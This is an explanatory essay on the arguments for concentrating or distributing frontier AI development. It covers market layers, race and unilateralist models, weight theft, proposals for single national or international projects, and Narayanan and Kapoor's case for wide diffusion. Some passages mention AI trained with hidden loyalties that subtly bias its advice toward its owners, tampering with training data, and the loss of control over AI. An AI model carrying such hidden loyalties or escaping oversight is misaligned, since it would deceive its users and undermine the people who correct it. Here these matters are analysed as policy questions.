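# Distributing AI development to prevent monopoly: the arguments for and against

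## What it means to concentrate or distribute AI development

The debate over distributing AI development is about how many organisations should be able to build the most capable AI systems, and who should be able to use, change or stop those systems. One side, whose prominent members include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, wants many independent developers, models that anyone can download, and competition law strong enough to keep any one company or state from controlling the technology. The other side holds that a few developers, perhaps only one, would be safer, easier to protect from theft and less wasteful.

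The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one begins with pre-training, in which a very large number of chips process an enormous amount of text and other data to produce a general model. This is usually the most expensive stage. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning, which adapts the general model to particular tasks using data chosen for those tasks. Many companies can afford to fine-tune a model, but very few can afford to pre-train one at the frontier. A developer is an organisation that trains its own large models, as opposed to a company that builds a product on somebody else's model.

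Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and outsiders can download, run and modify it. Other developers keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, which they can withdraw.

### The layers of supply

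An AI product reaches its user through a chain of suppliers known as the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies buy, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, house chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, which developers use to train models. Models then reach users through distribution channels, such as a search engine, a phone's operating system, an office suite or a popular chat app. The top layer is applications, which are products that do a specific job, such as searching case law for solicitors.

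Concentration at one layer of AI development implies little about concentration at the next. Ten developers might compete fiercely on price while all renting from two cloud companies and depending on one company's chips. The chip company could still decide which of the ten expanded. Conversely, one developer might own the only frontier model while thousands of firms fine-tune it and compete for customers. Investment also makes it harder to count independent competitors. When Vipra and Korinek listed the large technology companies behind the leading labs in 2023, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google's parent Alphabet had invested in Anthropic, whose chatbot competed with Google's own.

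Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four scenarios for the market based on two uncertainties: how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a competitive model will require. The bottleneck is in a different place in each scenario.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed to build one | Where value or control gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Applications and distribution channels, with cloud and chips still in few hands |
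| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | Infrastructure, and the few producers that can pay for it |
| Specialized Frontiers | Different in each field | Low | Holders of proprietary data in each field, with concentration persisting lower in the stack |
| Big AI | Clearly different in quality | High | A few developers with the capital of the largest technology companies |

Providers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. Measuring distribution by counting developers can miss this concentration among suppliers. In the Generic AI scenario, for example, more companies catch up with the frontier, but they all still depend on the same cloud and hardware suppliers.

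One company can also occupy several layers at once, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and builds them into its search engine and Android phone system. Integration can cut costs, but it can also let a company that is strong in one layer put pressure on rivals in another. For example, a firm that sells its own coding tool and also sells model access to rival toolmakers sets its competitors' costs as well as its own price. Vipra and Korinek identify this spread of market power into downstream uses as a particular concern for competition policy, and Gahntz sees a risk that it will squeeze application developers.

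In late 2026 the main frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, whose DeepMind unit builds Gemini. Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk started in 2023, also train large models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi, all of which have released open-weight models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already the leading commercial developers in Vipra and Korinek's survey of the market in mid-2023.

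### Three kinds of concentration

People who object to concentration in AI may be objecting to any of three kinds of power. The first is market power, the ability to set prices and decide who gets access. A developer without serious rivals can charge more, serve fewer customers or turn away a customer it dislikes. These are the standard harms of monopoly, and competition authorities know how to look for them.

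Political power is power over people and governments, and a company could hold a great deal of it while charging modest prices. Fears about this kind of power usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Davidson and Hadshar's *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a research note Forethought published in December 2024, describes how the leaders of a lone project could gain such power. They could keep the strongest systems for themselves. They could also train hidden loyalties into the systems they sold, so that the advice customers received subtly favoured the project's leaders, and few outside experts would be in a position to notice. At the extreme, a small group could use such systems to seize a state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more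 extreme scenario, which its author calls speculative but plausible. In it, capabilities grow so fast that whoever builds AGI first can decide the world's course alone, including whether to give back any of that power.

Control over how the technology develops is the power to decide which methods researchers pursue, how quickly, with what safeguards, and how the resulting models behave. A developer can gain this power without charging high prices or having political ambitions, because everyone else builds on its model. Its mistakes then spread wherever the model is used. Vipra and Korinek warn of systemic risk when one model, or a small set, is used throughout an economy. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they share a supplier, a method or a flaw.

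Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. Davidson and Hadshar describe a single project that would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies. Those companies would fine-tune the models and compete to sell access. This would probably lower prices and widen access, so it would remove much of the market power. But one organisation would still train every frontier model, choose the methods and have the best system first. Competing developers share their models because they would otherwise lose customers, whereas this project would share because policy required it, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that policy is easier to reverse.

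### What counts as a centralised project

Centralising AI development means reducing the number of developers that may train frontier models, in the extreme case to one. Distributing it means keeping several independent developers and wide access to capable models. Davidson and Hadshar examine the extreme case, and describe centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. In a later exchange with a reader, they defined a centralised world more precisely as one in which only one project does pre-training. They consider only the West, by which they mostly mean the United States, because they assume that no plausible AGI developer exists outside the US and China.

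Under this narrow definition, even severe regulation of several developers is not centralisation. Suppose that a public body must approve every training run likely to produce a significantly more capable model, and that three companies hold licences. The body can refuse a run, but each company keeps its own model weights, staff and customers. Experts at one company can examine another's claims, and a customer turned away by one can go to the next. If the government merged the three, all of that would disappear, even if the safety rules did not change. Davidson and Hadshar prefer this definition because they worry about one organisation having sole control of an extremely powerful technology. Close government involvement is not centralisation either, since a state can work with several companies through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

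Davidson and Hadshar made this clarification in reply to a reader, who had argued that if a central authority decides who can train which models, when and by what methods, one might as well call the result centralisation. The objection is sound for control over development, which a strict licensing body would centralise. It is weaker for market and political power, which the licensed companies would still divide among themselves. So the argument that a single project invites a coup is not by itself an argument against licensing, and a good case for licensing does not show that the licensed companies should merge.

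Licensing is one of several nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Others include export controls on chips and bans on open weights. Those who want AI widely distributed tend to trust more in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, OpenAI's chief executive writes in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement of the company's policy, that if AI makes new pathogens easier to create, society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. A government can pursue both nonproliferation and resilience, and the disagreement is largely over how far resilience can replace nonproliferation.

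### Several developers, open models, antitrust

Advocates of distribution rely on three remedies for different parts of the problem. Keeping several developers in existence spreads the ability to pre-train models. A rival with comparable skill has the expertise and motive to expose malpractice, and competition gives every developer a reason to sell its best systems instead of hoarding them. These remedies don't reduce the developers' shared dependence on the same chips and data centres. If the developers also train on similar data with similar methods, having several of them protects less against common-cause failure than it appears to.

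Open models let people other than the developer run and alter a model after it has been trained. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot raise the price of the copies or switch them off. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, free for research and commercial use. By then, outside researchers had already built many fine-tuned versions of its predecessor. But fine-tuning Llama does not give a company the means to pre-train a successor, so the company still depends on Meta's willingness to publish again. Vipra and Korinek add that large firms have an incentive to dominate open-source AI because doing so can entrench them. They also list growing safety risks among the drawbacks of open release. A developer cannot recall published weights, which protects honest users from a monopolist but also prevents anyone from cutting off malicious users.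 Much of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

Antitrust law limits what the leading companies may do and own. Authorities can block a merger, stop a company from selling below cost to drive out rivals, forbid a cloud provider to favour its own models, or break a company up. The usual aim is a contestable market, where new firms can enter easily enough to keep the leader in check. But antitrust can't make pre-training cheap, and Vipra and Korinek expect the frontier to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market at lower cost than several. They therefore want regulation like that of public utilities alongside antitrust. Antitrust also applies mainly to companies, and would do little about a single project set up by a government.

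### OpenAI as a counterweight, and its promise to step aside

The worry about a single controller predates today's AI products. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, according to court exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. A month later Altman proposed a plan that would have spread the benefits of AI widely but left control with five people. The project would build the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and a board of five, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide what that required when it was unclear.

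OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015) also said it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and that OpenAI hoped to become that institution.

By 2017 the founders had the same worry about one another. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the organisation's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one, and said it would be a bad idea to adopt a company structure that let Musk create one instead. Musk left in February 2018. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes him that month doubting that even Tesla, his car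 company, could become a "counterweight to Google". OpenAI chose these emails for publication while it was fighting Musk in court, so they are poor evidence of who behaved well, but they are better evidence that both sides feared Google, since each says so in its own words.

Yet OpenAI's 2018 charter included a promise that could have concentrated AI development. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to case-by-case agreements. The charter named no outside judge of which projects qualified. If the promise had come due, it would have removed one of the few serious competitors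 just as the technology approached its most powerful form, although the charter also committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI cited the promise to assist other projects instead of racing with them again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman neither repeated nor expressly revoked OpenAI's commitment to step aside. He said only that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and reported a post on Altman's personal blog that compared AGI to a "ring of power". In the post, he proposed sharing the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. In the principles, he likewise rejected a future in which a handful of companies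 controls superintelligence, and he defended OpenAI's own vertical integration as a way to lower costs.

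## The case for one developer or a few

Advocates of centralisation oppose proposals like Altman's. They argue that a badly built system might do irreversible harm, and that every extra developer is another organisation that might build one. They also argue that competition encourages developers to rush, that several companies are harder to protect from spies than one, and that training many similar models wastes money.

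### Another developer, another chance of disaster

If each of n developers independently has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, the total risk rises from 2 per cent with one developer to 9.6 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. The 2 per cent is invented, since nobody can measure the real figure. For any small p, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of developers at first, and more slowly later.

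In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states gain much stronger powers to police individuals and to solve global problems together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

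Some of the technologies Bostrom calls black balls make mass killing easy for individuals, and others tempt powerful states to strike first. The kind most like an AI accident is a technology with a hidden flaw, whose inventors go ahead because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the risks. Bostrom notes that the first developer's caution helps in such a case only if careless developers don't rush in afterwards. The risk of such a rush is the main reason for wanting to control the number of developers. But he regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and says that it yields no definitive policy until someone weighs the considerations he leaves out, including the dangers of stronger surveillance and world governance.

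The argument also assumes that sound systems at other companies couldn't contain the damage from one bad system. If they could, extra developers would add defenses as well as risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that defenders would keep up. An engineered virus copies itself faster than laboratories can develop a cure, and power and water systems often run software that nobody has patched for years. The paper acknowledges that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. The assumption is therefore more plausible for pathogens and attacks on old infrastructure than for hacking in general.

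The formula's other assumptions are doubtful too. If all the developers use the same flawed method, they will tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure stays closer to 2 per cent however many there are. That weakens the case for merging them, but it also weakens the hope that one developer's sound system will make up for another's bad one. The risk per developer, p, is also unlikely to stay the same after a merger. Five developers with a risk of 0.4 per cent each would be about as safe as one with a risk of 2 per cent. A merged developer could do more testing, but it would have no domestic rival with the skill to expose its mistakes. It might also attempt as many dangerous training runs as the five did between them, and the overall risk really depends on the number of dangerous attempts, not the number of developers.

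A related argument assumes only that people disagree honestly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take a step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates the value of the step with some random error. A harmful step will still happen if even one person overestimates its value badly enough. The formula is the same as before, where p is now the chance that any one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person goes ahead about half the time. In AI, the step might be a training run that most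 experts think reckless, or the release of a dangerous model's weights.

However, the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose don't require a merger. People can pool their evidence, or each can insist on a wider margin before acting. In one version of the model, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero, whereas each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for about 1. Five developers could adopt a rule like this without merging. The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a good step, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A merged project that gave every partner a veto would therefore be too cautious. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice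 to conform.

### How racing changes the risk

Rivalry can also raise p itself. Bostrom imagines that physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. The project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of this at three in a million, and they fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent.

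Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this worry in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams draws a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the project has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and a 30 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

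A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When enmity is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, an outcome economists call a Nash equilibrium.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by an amount proportional to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and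 falls as skill becomes more important relative to recklessness.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
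| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning all precautions as by having the greatest possible skill instead of none. Adding teams then raises the danger, whatever the teams know about their own or each other's skill. When μ is 5, skill matters far more, and adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own skill, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts precautions when the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely in a larger field.

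The model therefore suggests that fewer teams are safer in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. They also find that the danger is lowest when no team knows its own skill or any other team's. This is an argument against transparency, although they accept that secrecy can undermine trust.

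These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, every team knows exactly how much danger it creates by cutting precautions, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow development, no team learns from another's mistakes, and there is no regulator. A sole developer in the model has no reason to skimp on safety because it has nobody to beat, but a real one might skimp to save money or to meet a politician's deadline.

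### Fewer weights to guard

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the result of a training run worth billions without paying for it, and can remove the developer's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a spy could use a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service, to watch most AI companies' projects. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode released after the 2026 American midterm elections, the host Rob Wiblin judged it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing model weights from American companies, though he did not report a known theft.

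Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a single American project. If there are instead three projects with equally good models, the agency has to divide its effort, and its chance against each might fall to 20 per cent. It would still get at least one set of weights 49 per cent of the time. Its chance against each project would have to fall below about 16 per cent for three projects to be safer than one. Companies also differ in how well they guard their secrets, and the agency can concentrate on the most careless.

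However, thieves would concentrate on a single project, and one disloyal employee could give away the best model in the country. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Chinese nationals would necessarily make up a large fraction of the top researchers at an American project. Governments can also demand better security without merging companies. Wiblin suggests that Congress could forbid companies from training more powerful models until they have made theft much harder.

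### Paying for training once

The economic case for a single developer depends on the size of the fixed cost of training. Suppose training a frontier model costs $5 billion a year, and running it costs $1 per unit of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Customers use 10 billion units a year. If one firm serves them all, training adds 50 cents to the cost of each unit, and the average cost is $1.50. If four equal firms each train a model, each sells 2.5 billion units, so training adds $2.00 and the average cost is $3.00. The industry then spends $30 billion a year instead of $15 billion, and the extra $15 billion pays for training three more models.

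A monopolist might not pass its lower costs on to customers, though. With an average cost of $1.50, it could charge $4.00, whereas four firms competing for customers would struggle to charge much more than $3.00. The saving from having a single firm also shrinks as use grows. At 100 billion units a year, with training costs unchanged, the average cost would be $1.05 with one firm and $1.20 with four. So the argument for a single firm is strongest if training costs grow faster than sales.

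The example also treats the four models as identical. If they differ, customers get some variety for the extra money, and rival research teams may find improvements that a single team would miss. At the original level of use, a method that halved the running cost would save $5 billion a year, the price of a training run.

### Rival designs for a single project

Proposals for a single project differ mainly in who would control it and how much of the AI industry it would take over. The national version copies the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute it to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and say the government would use emergency powers to direct chips to a desert compound. A national project would end the race between American companies and put their model weights under the same security. It would also give one government control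 of the resulting AI, and it would not end the race with China.

International proposals try to address both problems. Their usual models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Interest in joint development has continued with *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

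Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to the supply of chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would accept inspections and agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would divide the encrypted weights among the founders.

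The monopoly might not need to last long to be useful. Forethought expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems start to speed up AI research, and argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could then be hugely valuable. A company with close rivals would find it hard to pause that long without losing its lead.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the project's votes, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block them but would need support from others to pass them. This fits poorly with Forethought's aim that no single country should control superintelligence. The author thinks it may still be the best arrangement available, assuming the United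 States would not accept less.

The main check on Washington would be kill switches for the data centres, which the leaders of all nine founding countries could use. But then the most nervous of the nine governments could stop the whole project on its own, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. The author doubts that the United States would agree to this, and mentions a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own chips.

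A broad coalition is also harder for outsiders to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that other states might hold back a single country's project by threatening war or cutting off the machines and parts it needs to make chips. Those threats are much weaker if the countries that make the machines are already members. An international project might therefore reduce the danger of a dictator within it while increasing its own power over everyone else.

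Davidson and Hadshar's pre-training body would still save on training costs and would end the race between Western developers to pre-train bigger models. If companies fine-tuned its models on the body's computers, there would be only one set of weights to secure, but if each company took a copy away, there might be as many sets as before. The body would also need AI research assistants for its own work, so it would have a powerful tool for improving AI before any of the companies did.

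Several writers called for public ownership in 2026, mostly for reasons other than preventing accidents. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. Neither aim requires a single developer, since a government that owned OpenAI and Anthropic could keep them as competitors instead of merging them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can confuse the issue as much as clarify it.

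President Trump has suggested something much milder. Asked by *TIME* about taking government stakes in the two companies, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As a precedent, the government bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board. A similar stake would not change the number of developers or their management.

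### Why a rival state might not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation but oppose a monopoly. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking every chip and stopping smugglers so that terrorists and small rogue states can't get any. They would also guard model weights closely and make companies block dangerous uses. They reject any project that seeks a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to leave every rival state at the mercy of whoever holds it.

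Their reason is that China would have two motives to stop an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. If the project succeeded, China would have to take orders from Washington. If the Americans lost control of their AI, China would suffer along with everyone else. China would therefore act before either happened. It could begin with espionage, then move to secret sabotage, such as persuading insiders to tamper with the training data. It could then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

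Burying the data centres would not remove the threat, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Construction would also take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. To make the standoff more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to agree on what would provoke an attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a consumer chatbot.

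Deterrence of this kind works only if a rival notices the project in time, can do it lasting damage and is willing to risk retaliation. The rival would also be responding to what a project could do, however many developers the country has. A private company on the verge of superintelligence might alarm Beijing as much as a government laboratory would, so keeping five American companies would not guarantee protection from sabotage. And the argument is mainly an objection to a national bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside an international "CERN for AI", remarking that it has attracted less interest from policymakers, but China would have less reason to sabotage a project it could join or inspect.

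Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But then a rival government will understand it too, and may start a war to avoid losing. They add that racing makes a loss of control more likely, and that even winning would concentrate enough power to threaten American democracy. They think cooperation is safer, and more realistic than it looks, because each side would prefer restraint if it could trust the other to do the same.

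The race model shows how a national merger could raise the risk of disaster. When no team knows anyone's skill, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company compete with a mild enmity of 0.3, and μ is 1. The risk is 44 per cent. If the five merge and enmity stays at 0.3, the two remaining teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. But if the merger looks like a bid for dominance and enmity rises to 1, the risk becomes 50 per cent, even with four fewer teams.

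### Bureaucracy and lost variety

Forethought's author still tentatively favours an international project, but lists worse decision-making, bureaucracy and concentrated power among the main reasons for doubt. They have become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Adam Thierer objects to central control more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated this time, because nuclear technology prompted the same calls and governments do control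 it closely.

A merger would also reduce the number of attempts to make AI safe. The same formula that gives the chance of at least one failure gives the chance of at least one success. If each of five developers has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a reliable method of alignment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. That chance would be lower if they all tried similar methods, and a single project with all their researchers might have a better than 30 per cent chance.

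A successful safety method would also have to spread to other developers. The company that found it might keep it secret to win customers, but a regulator that had seen it work could require something equally safe from everyone else. In the meantime, any failure would have to be survivable. That is more likely with today's systems than with future ones that could design weapons by themselves, so the case for merging developers may grow stronger as AI improves.

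## Narayanan and Kapoor's case for spreading AI widely

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that AI will ever need the kind of guarding a single project could provide. They expect most of the harm to come from people who use AI for their own ends, whether terrorists, governments or companies exploiting their customers. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they argue that concentrating AI in a few hands makes this harm worse. They want governments to strengthen society's defences and, more cautiously, to spread the technology.

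They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies must first build useful products and then reorganise their work around them. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) objected that anything on the scale of electricity already feels abnormal, and Narayanan replied that everyone should indeed take AI seriously. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor restate the causal claim behind the label, which matters more than the label itself, that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society can intervene at many points between a new capability and its effects.

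A phishing email tricks someone into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be enough, and that the main defences belong in email filters, web browsers and staff training. Defenders also need strong AI. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose its flaws. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose such tools, while determined attackers could train their own models.

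Narayanan and Kapoor usually trust markets and regulators to punish a careless company, but they admit that a very large company's failure might do enormous damage before they could act. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a vast scale. They consider this concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents, and cite it as a reason to favour decentralisation.

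### Two dangers with opposite remedies

Policymakers have to act before anyone knows whether AI will become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and perhaps beyond their control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will settle the question, since people on each side interpret the same evidence differently. They also expect a compromise to fail, because superintelligence and human misuse of AI call for opposite defences. Containing a superintelligence would require humanity to unite and put AI under central control. Defending against misuse requires keeping power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI more widely available.

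If a government allows only three companies to train frontier models, inspectors have fewer companies to watch, but everyone else must depend on those three for models. Publishing the companies' weights would end that dependence, but inspectors could no longer see who was using the models or for what. Some measures, such as making developers disclose more about their models, help against both misuse and monopoly.

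One could instead estimate the chance of each outcome and choose the policy with the best expected result. If a restriction does 1 unit of harm to society and would prevent a catastrophe that does 100, it is worth having when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. But if one forecaster puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, they will still disagree about whether to adopt the restriction. These numbers are invented, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that real estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Insurers can study past car crashes, and poker players can calculate the odds of a hand, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model.

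Narayanan and Kapoor rely on two principles instead. The first is that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The second is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The first principle doesn't settle whether to restrict AI or spread it, since each could do harm in one of the two futures. Their case for spreading AI therefore depends on the second, and someone who rejected it could accept much of their account of AI and still favour restrictions.

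In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of applying that principle selectively. The project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Alexander and colleagues ask whether rules to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, which Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about, would pass the same test.

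They also deny that the dilemma is so stark. They write that almost nobody wants to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone. They expect corporate AI to become dangerous long before open models do, so they would regulate the largest companies or have countries agree to slow down together. Either policy would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the leading companies' power over everyone else. This answer works while the most dangerous models are secret. If a large company published a model as powerful as its rivals' secret ones, a rule for large companies would also restrict open release, and the dilemma would return.

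### Why they reject nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods. Rich companies and states can easily pay for training, so restricting them would take unprecedented international coordination.

Better algorithms and cheaper chips also keep lowering the cost of any given capability. If training a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $31 million in five years and $1 million in ten. Inspectors could start by watching a few enormous data centres, but they would eventually have to watch thousands of ordinary ones, and criminals would ignore the licensing rules.

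The falling cost makes it hard to suppress a particular capability permanently. But the newest models remain extremely expensive, so a government might still control who has them for a while. Its chances also depend on whom it wants to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have terrorists and small rogue states in mind. China can train its own models, but a terrorist group has to wait for a theft, an open release or a much lower price.

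Narayanan and Kapoor also think restrictions would create new dangers. With fewer developers, more applications would rely on the same model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit it in all of them. They compare this to the worms, or self-copying programs, that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The comparison holds only if separate developers' models have different flaws, which is an empirical question.

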